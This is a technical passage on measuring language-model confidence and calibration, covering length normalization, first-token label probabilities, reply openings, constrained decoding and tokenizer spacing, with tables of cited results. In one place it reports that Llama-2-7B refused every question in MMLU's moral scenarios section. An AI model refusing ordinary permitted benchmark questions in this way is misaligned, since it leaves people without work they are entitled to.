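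Length normalization was in use well before chat models. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, tested it on translation and speech recognition, averaging the predictions of several models for each task. They ranked outputs by log-probability, with and without dividing by length, and checked whether the least certain outputs were the worst. A perfect ranking scores 100 percent and a useless one scores 0. Normalization raised the score from 30.7 to 46.6 percent for English-German news translation, and from 26.6 to 66.8 percent for recordings of meetings.

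Length normalization failed badly when Malinin and Gales tested whether the English-German system's uncertainty could distinguish French sentences from English ones. They measured uncertainty with entropy, which is how widely the probability is spread at each position. Normalization lowered the AUROC from 63.7 percent to 27.1 percent, far below the 50 percent of guessing, so the system typically looked more certain about French than about English.

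The models often copied the French words into the output with high confidence. Malinin and Gales think longer sentences were more likely to contain a token the models failed to copy, and uncertainty was much higher at those tokens. Summing over the tokens preserves that signal, while dividing by the length dilutes it among the confidently copied tokens.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found a related problem in text classification, where the model chooses among category names. When Llama 3.1 8B classified one set of questions by topic, raw probabilities made it choose short names such as "Health" and "Sports" too often. After length normalization, it chose "Business & Finance" too often, because "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &".

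Normalization barely changed the average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, across eight datasets. With five solved examples in the prompt, the average went from 54.2 to 54.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 49.7 to 48.7 for Mistral 7B, and did not change for Qwen2.5 7B. Scores on individual datasets sometimes changed much more, in both directions. For Llama, F1 rose from 55.9 to 64.1 on CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant, and fell from 83.4 to 80.0 on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia topics.

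Their remedy divides each name's geometric mean by the value it has after a neutral input such as "N/A". Holtzman and colleagues similarly subtract the log-probability without the question, but not per token. The remedy raised the Llama model's average to 63.5 and gave the lowest ECE of the five methods they compared on that model. Dividing by the neutral value without first normalizing for length gave an average F1 of only 15.4, because it overcorrected in favor of long names.

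Normalization can also worsen the ranking of answers by confidence in multiple-choice questions. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) listed the options in the prompt, scored the text of each one, and renormalized either the sums or the per-token means. The table gives the AUROC of each confidence.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, sum | ARC-Challenge, mean | TruthfulQA, sum | TruthfulQA, mean |
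|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.742 | 0.593 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.693 | 0.557 | 0.634 | 0.611 |
| Phi-2 | 0.693 | 0.547 | 0.659 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.533 | 0.511 | 0.578 | 0.614 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.537 | 0.484 | 0.503 | 0.562 |

The sum did better than the mean in eight of the ten comparisons, and the two exceptions were models that scored poorly throughout. With errors limited to at most 20 percent, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model can answer 67.9 percent of ARC-Challenge questions using the sum, but only 2.6 percent using the mean. Some of this difference comes from accuracy, since the two scores sometimes choose different options.

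The ranking is probably poor because dividing by length shrinks the differences between options. Suppose two options have ten tokens each and their summed log-probabilities differ by 5. A softmax over the sums gives confidences of 0.99 and 0.01. The means differ by only 0.5, so a softmax over them gives 0.62 and 0.38. When all the options have length $T$, dividing by $T$ is the same as applying a temperature of $T$ to the softmax over the options. Questions with long options therefore get flatter confidences than questions with short ones, even when the questions are equally hard.

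### Why a geometric mean is not a probability

The raw product of the token probabilities is the probability that the model writes exactly this string when sampling at temperature 1. Anyone could check it by sampling many replies and counting how often the string appears. Renormalizing the product over the listed options gives the probability that the model writes this option, given that it writes one of them.

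The geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities is not the probability of any event. If a model has two possible tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 at every position, it can write eight strings of three tokens. Each string has a probability of 0.125, and these probabilities add up to 1. The geometric mean for each string is 0.5, and the eight geometric means add up to 4. Dividing each geometric mean by their sum gives a valid distribution, but it generally differs from the one the model samples from.

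The raw product isn't the probability that an answer is correct either, as the different wordings of "Canberra" showed. But for a fixed set of answers with one wording each, the theory of next-token training gives some reason to expect the product, renormalized over that set, to match accuracy. There is no such argument for the geometric mean, which is a typical probability per token and depends heavily on how predictable the writing is.

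*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects measured calibration. The researchers gave five tuned models more than two thousand math word problems. They computed both the geometric and the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities, first over the whole reply, including the reasoning, and then over the final answer alone.

The arithmetic mean over the whole reply had a lower ECE than either answer-only score in all 15 combinations of model and test. Some of its ECE values were very small, such as 0.006 for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Ma and colleagues conclude that calibrated confidence comes from adding up small differences in probability across the reasoning.

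The same results suggest that the good calibration on easy tests is largely a coincidence. GSMHard is GSM8K with larger numbers, so the wording is similar but the arithmetic is harder. A model's average confidence cannot exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum when confidence is above accuracy in every bin. The table gives this upper limit for the geometric mean over the whole reply.

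| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K limit on average confidence | GSMHard accuracy | GSMHard limit on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.775 | 0.867 | 0.258 | 0.855 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.650 | 0.869 | 0.320 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.938 | 0.966 | 0.701 | 0.957 |

On GSMHard the calibration errors are so large that average confidence was almost certainly at or near the limit. So for Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell by 52 percentage points from GSM8K to GSMHard, while average confidence fell by at most about one point. This difference is the main reason its ECE rose from 0.092 to 0.597. The results for the other two models are less clear but broadly fit this pattern.

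The mean can still be useful for ranking answers. Ma and colleagues plotted the running average of token probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and found that it tended to rise during replies that ended in a right answer and fall during those that ended in a wrong one. That difference helps AUROC, but calibration still requires fitting the score to labeled data.

### Scaling by the other answers in the dataset

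Another way to get a number between 0 and 1 is to stretch the scores over the range found in the test. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, took the negative log-probability $U$ of each answer and computed

$$C = 1 - \frac{\min(U, q_{0.98}) - U_{\min}}{q_{0.98} - U_{\min}}$$

Here $U_{\min}$ is the lowest value in the dataset and $q_{0.98}$ is the 98th percentile. The most likely answer gets a confidence of 1, and the least likely ones get 0.

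An answer's confidence then depends on the other questions in the test. If $U$ is 2 and the range is 0 to 4, the confidence is 0.5. Adding harder questions that raise the maximum to 10 increases the confidence to 0.8, although the model's answer and its probability haven't changed.

For example, Llama 3.2 3B answered 79.0 percent of the yes/no questions in BoolQ correctly, but its average scaled confidence was 0.587. The ECE was 0.203, equal to the difference between the two, so the model appeared underconfident in every bin. The scaling alone could produce this, because it assigns a confidence of 0 to the least certain answers, even though a pure guess would be right about half the time. The scaling keeps the order of the answers within a dataset, apart from ties at the bottom, so the AUROC of 0.673 is much more meaningful than the ECE.

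### Fitting the score to accuracy

Fitting a length-normalized score to answers already marked right or wrong turns it into a usable confidence. Two methods are temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve from score to accuracy that never falls as the score rises.

Ma and colleagues tried it on the scores for the answer tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, the ECE of the geometric mean fell from 0.615 to 0.065. For the arithmetic mean, 50 labeled examples were enough for a substantial improvement.

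The fitted curves often failed on other datasets or models. Ma and colleagues fitted one to Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic means on GSMHard and applied it to the same model on GSM8K, which raised the ECE by 0.189. A curve fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on the same benchmark by 0.458. Some transfers helped, including Llama's from GSM8K to GSMHard, but it would be hard to predict which ones will.

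When comparing base and tuned models, a calibration curve fitted to the base model shouldn't be applied to the tuned one. If each model has its own curve, both may end up with a low ECE, and the calibration gap largely disappears. AUROC can still measure whether tuning has made the scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Length bias in the grading

Fitting or testing a score requires graded answers, and the method used to grade free-form answers can have its own length bias. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared eight uncertainty scores using seven grading methods, on four tuned models and four question sets. The ranking of the scores changed with the grading method.

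If the grading errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, they do limited harm. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. The analysis by Santilli and colleagues then simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. All AUROC values move toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so their order stays the same.

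A confidence score can look more accurate than it is when it shares a length bias with the grading method. The raw sum gives longer answers lower confidence, and ROUGE-L F1, a common grading method based on word overlap with a reference answer, also gives them lower marks. If ROUGE-L F1 marks a long correct answer as wrong, the sum's low confidence looks justified. Santilli and colleagues found that using answer length alone as the uncertainty score was competitive under word-overlap grading but came last when a language model did the grading. When they compared grading methods with human judgments of 450 answers, the language-model graders agreed best with people.

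Grading can therefore make raw sums look better than per-token means. This is less of a concern for multiple-choice and math questions, where graders can check the answer exactly. It is more of a concern for a calibration gap in free-form answers, because tuning often changes the length of replies and ECE is calculated from the same grades.

### What tuning does to the mean

A base model with a short-answer prompt may reply "Canberra". A tuned model is more likely to write "The capital of Australia is Canberra." Suppose both models give "Canberra" a probability of 0.60 where it appears, and the tuned model gives each of the six other tokens in its sentence a probability of 0.99. The product of the sentence's token probabilities is 0.56, close to the base model's 0.60, but their geometric mean is 0.92.

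If both models are right in 60 percent of such cases, the base model is perfectly calibrated and the tuned model has an ECE of 0.32. The whole gap comes from six tokens that have almost nothing to do with which city is the capital. In a 40-token reply with the same pattern, the geometric mean would be 0.98.

Long reasoning can have the opposite effect. By the time a model states its final answer, its reasoning has usually determined that answer. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B answered 81.0 percent of the GSMHard problems correctly, and the ECE of its answer tokens was 0.190. These figures add up to 1, so the model gave its final answers a probability of almost exactly 1, whether they were right or wrong. Averaging over the whole reply lowers the confidence because it includes less probable tokens from the reasoning. Whether extra tokens raise or lower the mean therefore depends on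 whether they are more or less probable than the answer tokens.

Little direct evidence shows how much reply style adds to reported calibration gaps. Ma et al. and Santilli et al. tested only tuned models. A direct test would compute the geometric mean for a base model and its tuned version twice, once on each model's own replies and once on the same set of answer strings. If the gap were much larger on the models' own replies, reply style would be a likely cause.

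Some researchers have tried to improve on the plain mean of the log-probabilities by using an average that gives more weight to the tokens that matter. MARS (meaning-aware response scoring) uses a separate model to estimate how much each token contributes to answering the question. Contextualized sequence likelihood takes its weights from the model's attention while the model checks the answer. Attention is the internal mechanism that controls how much each token draws on others.

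MARS divides half of the total weight equally among all tokens and the other half according to their importance. In the Canberra sentence, if all the importance goes to the city's name, the score falls from 0.92 to 0.74, which is closer to 0.60 but still too high. Like the unweighted geometric mean, the weighted one is not the probability of an event. These methods may rank answers better, but their scores also need to be calibrated before they are used as confidences.

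When comparing a base model with its tuned version, it is safer to score the same short answer in both, which avoids differences in length. If the answers do differ in length, the comparison should include both the raw sum and the per-token mean, along with the average number of tokens in each model's replies.

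## Reading the probability at the point where the model answers

Scoring a label avoids the length problem, but the label's probability depends on where in the reply it is read. Most researchers read it at the first token, which works if the model would start its reply with a label. But a tuned model may start with "Sure" or "The answer is", and the label probabilities at the first token then apply to a reply the model would rarely give.

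### How often the first token disagrees with the written answer

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, took two answers from tuned models for each question: the label with the highest first-token probability, and the option that a trained classifier identified as the model's choice in its full written reply. On MMLU, the two answers often differed even though they instructed the models to "only give a single letter". Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, used the same instruction and added Gemma-7B, shown in the last row of the table.

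| Tuned model | Questions where the answers differ | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

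These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the rates are out of date, but they show how badly the method can fail. Gemma-7B's written answers were correct for half the questions, but its first-token labels were correct only slightly more often than random guesses.

The mismatches between the first token and the written answer had several causes. Llama 2 models began every reply with a space token, and Gemma usually repeated the word "Answer:" before its letter. Llama-2-7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, although its label probabilities still gave an answer to each one. Its mismatch rate reached 66.2 percent on survey questions about public issues, where refusals were common. A format example in the prompt could also distort the first token. When the example ended with "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C about 85 percent of the time for Llama-2-70B, while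 the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

Neither paper measured calibration, but a mismatch between the first token and the written answer affects it directly. If researchers grade the written answer but take the confidence from the first token, then for about half of Llama-2-7B's replies, the confidence belongs to a different answer from the one they grade. Taking both the answer and the confidence from the first token is consistent, but the resulting ECE describes choices that users would often not see.

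### Separating the answer from the format

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, split the probability of a reply into two factors. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the reply, and $F$ the reply's format, such as "starts with a label" or "starts with a sentence". If every reply has exactly one format, then

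$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

The first factor expresses answer uncertainty, or how the model divides its probability among the possible answers once the format is settled. The second expresses format uncertainty, or how likely the model is to use that format. Only one product is needed here, instead of the usual sum over every format, because a reply has zero probability under any format except its own.

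The format's probability is the sum over all replies that have it, a set written $\mathcal{Y}_F$:

$$p(F \mid x) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_F} p(y \mid x)$$

For the format "starts with a label", this sum is the label mass, and the first factor is the renormalized confidence. In the original Australia example, B's probability of 0.69 is its renormalized confidence of 0.862 times the label mass of 0.80.

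He et al. tested how much each factor matters by comparing base models from the Llama and Llama 2 families (7 to 70 billion parameters) with their tuned versions, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. They used seven sets of multiple-choice questions, with no solved examples (zero-shot) or up to five (few-shot). They measured confidence as the raw probability of the chosen label over the whole vocabulary.

They also printed the labels in two ways. In the "A" format, the prompt ended with "Answer:" and the label had to come next. In the "(A)" format, the prompt ended with "Answer: (". A model that is about to write a sentence rarely starts with a parenthesis, so supplying one mostly fixes the answer's format before the label. He and colleagues recorded the probability of the parenthesis separately, as an estimate of the format factor.

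Without examples, the base models looked badly underconfident in the "A" format because their label mass was low, which left even the chosen label with little probability. Solved examples raised the label mass and brought confidence close to accuracy. In the "(A)" format, adding examples changed calibration much less. The probability of the parenthesis rose with examples much as the label mass had in the "A" format. This is good evidence that the examples mainly got the base models to use the expected format, and that the models already divided probability reasonably among the answers without them.

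The tuned models already tended strongly to answer with a label. They were overconfident in both formats, with and without examples, and the examples barely changed their calibration. Low label mass can't explain their overconfidence, because it can only make raw confidence too low. Renormalizing never lowers a label's confidence, so it would have left these models at least as overconfident.

The tuned models were overconfident throughout only with plain prompts. When He and colleagues put the questions into a conversation layout, the tuned models became underconfident in the "A" format without examples and stayed overconfident in the "(A)" format. Adding solved examples improved their calibration, but only to about the level of the plain prompts. He and colleagues also ran training experiments to find out which factor tuning changes, and the results are relevant to the later question of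 how much miscalibration comes from training.

### Raw and renormalized confidence

Suppose a model that prefers full sentences gives these first-token probabilities for the Australia question:

| Label | Raw probability | Renormalized confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A (Sydney) | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| B (Canberra) | 0.05 | 0.625 |
| C (Melbourne) | 0.005 | 0.0625 |
| D (Perth) | 0.005 | 0.0625 |
| Total | 0.08 | 1 |

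The model's confidence in Canberra is 0.05 or 0.625, depending on whether the researcher divides by the label mass of 0.08.

Renormalizing the probabilities can reverse the sign of the calibration gap between a base model and its tuned version. Suppose the base model gives the same probabilities on every question and is right 70 percent of the time. Its ECE is 0.65 with raw probabilities and 0.075 with renormalized ones. The tuned version is also right 70 percent of the time, but it puts 0.90 on the chosen label and has a label mass of almost 1, so its ECE is about 0.20 either way. Tuning therefore seems to reduce ECE by about 0.45 with raw probabilities and increase it by about 0.125 with renormalized ones. He et al. saw something like this in real models. On some tasks where the base models were underconfident without examples in the prompt, the tuned models had lower ECE.

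The raw probability is the right quantity for predicting what the model will write. If an application accepts only a bare letter, a label mass of 0.08 means that about 92 percent of replies sampled at temperature 1 will fail. The raw probability is misleading as a measure of confidence in the answer, because it falls when the model tends to reply in full sentences, even if the model is not uncertain about Australia's capital. It can also distort the ranking of answers across questions, since the label mass may vary between questions for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

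Renormalized confidence is the better measure of how the model chooses among the options. It also has a clear meaning, the probability of B given that the reply starts with a label. But only a small and unusual share of replies may start that way. In the example, the other 92 percent of replies could nearly all name Canberra or nearly all name Sydney, so the model's overall probability of answering B could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.97.

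*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) shows that label probabilities can be excellent or almost worthless when the model is unlikely to start its answer with a label. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the most likely first token was a label for only 2.4 percent of questions with Llama-3.1-8B and for none with Gemma-2-9B. Choosing the most probable label still gave Llama an accuracy of 97.1 percent, but Gemma got only 31.8 percent. The reading position caused Gemma's low score, since its accuracy rose to 98.3 percent when the researchers read the labels at a better one. After renormalization, the label probabilities add up to 1 for both models, so their sum doesn't show whether they are reliable.

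When the label mass is small, renormalized confidence is also more sensitive to letters that aren't used as labels. "A" is also an English word, and a reply could begin "A common mistake is to choose Sydney". Cappelletti and colleagues call this misinterpretation, and they use misalignment for cases where the most likely first token isn't a label at all. If half of A's 0.02 in the table comes from replies like that one, removing it raises B's renormalized confidence from 0.625 to 0.71. With a label mass of 0.80, removing the same 0.01 would hardly change B's confidence.

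Anyone reporting renormalized confidence should also report the label mass, separately for the base and tuned models. An average can hide a split between questions with a mass near 1 and questions with a mass near 0, so the share of questions with a mass below some threshold, such as 0.5, is also useful. If the mass is close to 1 for every question, the raw and renormalized confidences are nearly equal, so the choice between them matters little.

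### Fixing the opening of the reply

Researchers can often avoid the problem by writing the first words of the reply themselves, stopping where a label is the natural next token, and reading the probabilities there. For the Australia question, they might begin the reply with "The correct option is:", which the model treats as the start of its own reply. The method needs no training or extra generation.

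Cappelletti and colleagues tested such an opening on eight tuned models and 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. Their default wording was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". They counted a first token as valid if the most likely token in the whole vocabulary was a label, allowing for spaces or line breaks before it. They then measured adaptive calibration error (ACE) for four of the models. ACE works like the static calibration error that Oh and Hwang used, except that every bin holds the same number of questions, which avoids nearly empty bins. The results on MMLU were:

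| Tuned model | Valid first tokens, no opening | Valid first tokens, with opening | ACE, no opening | ACE, with opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 0.206 | 0.129 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 0.246 | 0.213 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 0.187 | 0.167 |

ACE also fell for all four models on the three other question sets where Cappelletti and colleagues measured it. The drop of 0.077 for Llama-3.1-8B is a little larger than GPT-4's calibration gap of 0.067, although ACE and ECE are different measures. A researcher who read this model's labels at the first token would attribute a sizable error to tuning when the reading position caused part of it.

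The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The opening raised Llama's accuracy on MMLU from 63.1 to 68.4 percent, and for an overconfident model, higher accuracy reduces the error even if confidence stays the same. At least one published value, the ACE of 0.444 for Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA without the opening, also doesn't fit the definition of ACE. ACE averages the gaps over the option positions, so with four options, a right answer can add at most 0.375 to the average and a wrong one at most 0.5. At the model's accuracy of 71.2 percent, ACE cannot exceed about 0.41.

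An opening works better for some models than for others. On 59 percent of MMLU questions, Phi-4's most likely next token was not a label even with the opening. On Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations, the opening reduced the share of Ministral-8B's first tokens that were valid from 94.3 to 71.5 percent. The label mass therefore still needs checking after the opening.

Telling the model to answer with only a label works less well. It raised Llama's MMLU accuracy by only 0.6 points and lowered Mistral-Nemo's from 65.1 to 58.1 percent. Changing the wording of the opening made less difference. Over ten openings, including "I choose:" and much longer phrases, Llama's MMLU accuracy averaged 66.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. Cappelletti and colleagues compared only accuracy across the ten, so it is unclear whether a phrase such as "After thorough consideration"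 makes a model more confident. A trailing space in the opening can also matter, as the next section explains.

Cappelletti and colleagues checked for misinterpretation by counting how many different tokens came second when the first was a valid label. If the label really is the answer, the reply should stop there or continue predictably, for instance with a period. Adding the opening reduced the number of different second tokens from about 40 to about 5 for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, even though far more replies started with a label.

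This method measures confidence as the probability of B given a reply that begins with the chosen words. That is a fair measure if the model would have given a short answer anyway, but the opening stops a model that would otherwise have worked through the problem first. Cappelletti and colleagues found that short answers after an opening were noticeably less accurate than full written replies on MathQA (math problems) and ARC-Challenge. They used a larger Llama model to identify the option chosen in each reply.

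They tested only tuned models, so their results don't show how an opening affects the calibration gap between base and tuned models. To test that, the same words can be added to the end of the base model's prompt. The parenthesis that He and colleagues supplied is a very short opening of this kind, and it worked for both types of model. The fairest starting point is probably to use a short opening, renormalize the confidence, and report the label mass, so that neither model's measured confidence is lowered by how it usually starts a reply.

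### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding guarantees a label by removing every other token before the software picks one. The softmax then runs over the labels alone:

$$p_{\text{constrained}}(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{labels}} e^{z_j}}$$

This is the formula for renormalized confidence. In the example with a label mass of 0.08, constrained decoding gives B a probability of 0.625, as before. The application always receives a usable letter, but the letter comes from the same logits at the same position.

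An opening changes the input, so the model computes new logits. On MMLU, choosing Gemma-2-9B's most likely first-token label gave an accuracy of 33.9 percent without an opening and 72.1 percent with one. Constrained decoding that always picks the most likely token would not improve on the 33.9 percent, because it would return the same labels. The two methods work well together because the opening puts the label where the model answers, and the constraint excludes the few remaining stray tokens.

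Constrained decoding can also distort the confidence when answers have several tokens, though not when each answer is a single token. Suppose an application permits two answers, "Port Augusta" and "Whyalla". The model gives "Port" a probability of 0.40 and "Whyalla" 0.20. After "Port", it gives "Augusta" only 0.10, because most of the probability is on "Lincoln", which isn't permitted. The full strings have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.20, so the renormalized confidence in Port Augusta is 0.17. Constrained decoding instead renormalizes over the permitted tokens at each step. It gives "Port" 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, and then "Augusta" 1, so the confidence becomes 0.67.

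Constrained confidence is the correct quantity when the application uses constrained decoding, because it is the probability of the answer users receive. Calibration measurements for such a system should include any damage the constraint does.

### Reading the label later in the reply

Researchers can also let the model write its reply, find the label in it, and read the probability at that position. This follows the model's own format, so it matches the written answer better than the first token does. Wang and colleagues tried a simple version, reading the second token for Llama 2 to skip the space and the third for Gemma to skip "Answer:". When they changed the wording of the questions or the order of the options, the choices read this way were slightly more stable than those read from the first token, but less stable than the written answers.

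Reading the probability at a fixed position works only for models with very regular replies. In general, software has to find the label in each reply, and a reply may mention several labels before the final answer.

The label may also come after the model has already stated its answer. In the reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra, so the answer is B," the model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.60 and then give "B" 0.99. Reading the label gives a confidence of 0.99, which misses the uncertainty about the city because the model only has to match a name to a letter by that point. Long reasoning had the same effect on Qwen3-8B's final answers to math problems.

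Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.59 for this example, but only because none of the earlier words determines the answer. The model's total probability of answering B is a sum over all the replies that end in B, and a single reply gives just one term. Sampling many replies and counting the answers estimates this sum, but requires generating every reply in full. With 20 replies, the estimate can only change in steps of 0.05, so measuring small differences in confidence takes many more replies.

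Reading the probability where the model answers is most useful for checking the other methods. If the answers in a sample of written replies mostly match the most probable label after an opening, the reading after the opening identifies the model's answer with less compute, although its confidence could still be wrong. If they often differ, neither renormalization nor a constraint will fix the mismatch.

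### What hosted models return

With an open model, researchers can read the logit of every token at any position. A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and the provider decides which probabilities to return, usually the log-probabilities of the chosen token and a few alternatives.

OpenAI's newest models are the most restricted. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide current in late November 2026, developers can request log-probabilities only with the reasoning effort set to "none". That setting is available on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide. Calibration measured on the three models that have it therefore describes answers without reasoning, which may differ from what customers receive, since GPT-6.1 Terra's default effort is medium.

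OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gave a maximum of five alternatives per position, and the number has since grown. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that requests for two or more alternatives failed on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, though a request for 20 later succeeded on GPT-5.4. In another forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported getting empty lists of log-probabilities after turning on Structured Outputs, OpenAI's feature for forcing replies into a fixed layout. These reports concern older models but are a good reason to run a few test requests before planning a study.

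Google added log-probabilities to its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). The documentation for LangChain, a software library that connects to Gemini, gives a range of 1 to 20 alternatives per position. Access also depends on the interface, as a developer reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer interface lacked the older one's log-probability settings.

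Together AI, which hosts open models, returns up to 20 alternative tokens per position. It warns developers that a confidence of 0.7 from one model isn't equivalent to 0.7 from another, so a threshold chosen for one model needs retesting on the next.

Older results may also be impossible to repeat. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, lists shutdown dates of October 23, 2026, for GPT-4 and January 14, 2027, for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Researchers have only a few weeks left to recheck calibration results for GPT-4o with a different extraction method, unless they saved the full lists of probabilities.

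### When a label is missing from the list

A list of 5 or 20 tokens may not contain all four labels. Treating a missing label's probability as zero overstates confidence in the others, and dropping the question may remove unusual cases. Calculating a range is better than either.

A missing label can't be more likely than the last token on the list. All the missing tokens together also can't have more than the probability left over from the list. Let $q_1, \ldots, q_n$ be the listed probabilities in descending order, $S$ the total for the labels that appear, and $m$ the number of missing labels. The missing labels then have at most

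$$U = \min\Bigl(m\,q_n,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\Bigr)$$

and the renormalized confidence $c$ of a listed label with probability $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{S + U} \le c \le \frac{p}{S}$$

Suppose a provider returns these five tokens for the Australia question: "The" at 0.85, "B" at 0.05, "Sure" at 0.03, "A" at 0.02 and "Answer" at 0.01. C and D are missing, so each has at most 0.01, the lowest listed probability. Together they have at most 0.02, which is a tighter limit than the 0.04 left over. A and B add up to 0.07, so the total for all four labels is between 0.07 and 0.09. B's renormalized confidence is therefore between 0.05/0.09 and 0.05/0.07, or 0.56 to 0.71. This range includes the true value from the earlier table, 0.625. Setting the missing labels to zero would have given 0.71.

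If the label of interest is the missing one, its raw probability is between 0 and the smaller of $q_n$ and the leftover probability. If no label appears in the list, renormalized confidence could be anything from 0 to 1. If the provider returns only the chosen token and it is a label, its renormalized confidence is between its raw probability and 1. That range is narrow for a label at 0.95 but too wide to be useful for one at 0.05.

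A longer list narrows the range, and a good reply opening narrows it more by moving probability onto the labels. Some interfaces also let developers add a bias to chosen tokens' logits before sampling. OpenAI's accepts values from −100 to 100, though support for settings varies by model. Adding the same bias $b$ to all four labels multiplies each exponential by $e^b$, so their shares stay the same while they move up the list. In the example, a bias of 5 raises the label mass from 0.08 to about 0.93, and B's share is still 0.625. This works only if the returned log-probabilities include the bias, which a single request with and without it will show. The original label mass $M$ can then be recovered from the new one, $M'$:

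$$\frac{M}{1-M} = e^{-b}\,\frac{M'}{1-M'}$$

Where these ranges remain wide, evaluators can calculate ECE twice, once with every confidence at its lower limit and once with every confidence at its upper limit. The two results show how sensitive ECE is to the missing labels, but they don't strictly bound the true ECE, because the smallest error may come from values in between.

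## Spaces, examples, labels and option order in the prompt

Even with a good reading position, small details of the prompt can change the measured confidence. The smallest is the space after "Answer:".

### The space before the label

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so "D" and " D" are different vocabulary entries with different logits. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. For the Australia question, a researcher can therefore read B in two ways:

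```
Separate space:   [Answer] [:] [ ]    next token: [B]
Joined space:     [Answer] [:]        next token: [ B]
```

The space before the letter in "Answer: B" can be a separate token or part of the letter's token, and the text looks the same either way. If the space is separate, the answer token is identical to the letter in the list of options. If it is joined to the letter, the tokens match how the tokenizer splits ordinary text, so the model has probably seen that version far more often in training.

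Researchers have handled the space before the answer letter differently, as Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025) point out in *Mind the Gap*. The original MMLU paper joined the space to the letter, the two 2024 papers by Wang and colleagues on mismatched answers separated it, and the Lighteval testing library does one or the other depending on the dataset.

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense compared the two versions on 15 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, using renormalized label probabilities. On MMLU without solved examples, joining the space to the label raised accuracy for all 15 models and lowered ECE for 12. Thirteen of the accuracy gains and ten of the ECE drops were statistically significant. The table marks significance only for improvements, so it doesn't show whether the largest rise in ECE, 0.010 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, was significant.

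Accuracy changed enough to alter which model ranked first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was the most accurate when the space was separate, and Qwen 2.5 72B was the most accurate when it was joined. The same pattern mostly held on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, joining the space raised Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy from 63.3 to 75.0 percent.

Further checks used the Llama 3.1 8B base model on MMLU. With five solved examples in the prompt, joining the space still raised accuracy from 63.9 to 65.8 percent. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the accuracy gain was no longer significant, but ECE fell from 0.064 to 0.038. In Spanish, German, French, Hindi and Chinese versions of the test, ECE fell by 0.02 to 0.05.

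### What the space does to a calibration gap

*Mind the Gap* includes four base models together with their tuned versions. The calibration gaps below follow from its MMLU results.

| Model pair | Base ECE, separate | Base ECE, joined | Tuned ECE, separate | Tuned ECE, joined | Gap, separate | Gap, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.074 | 0.017 | 0.203 | 0.204 | 0.129 | 0.186 |
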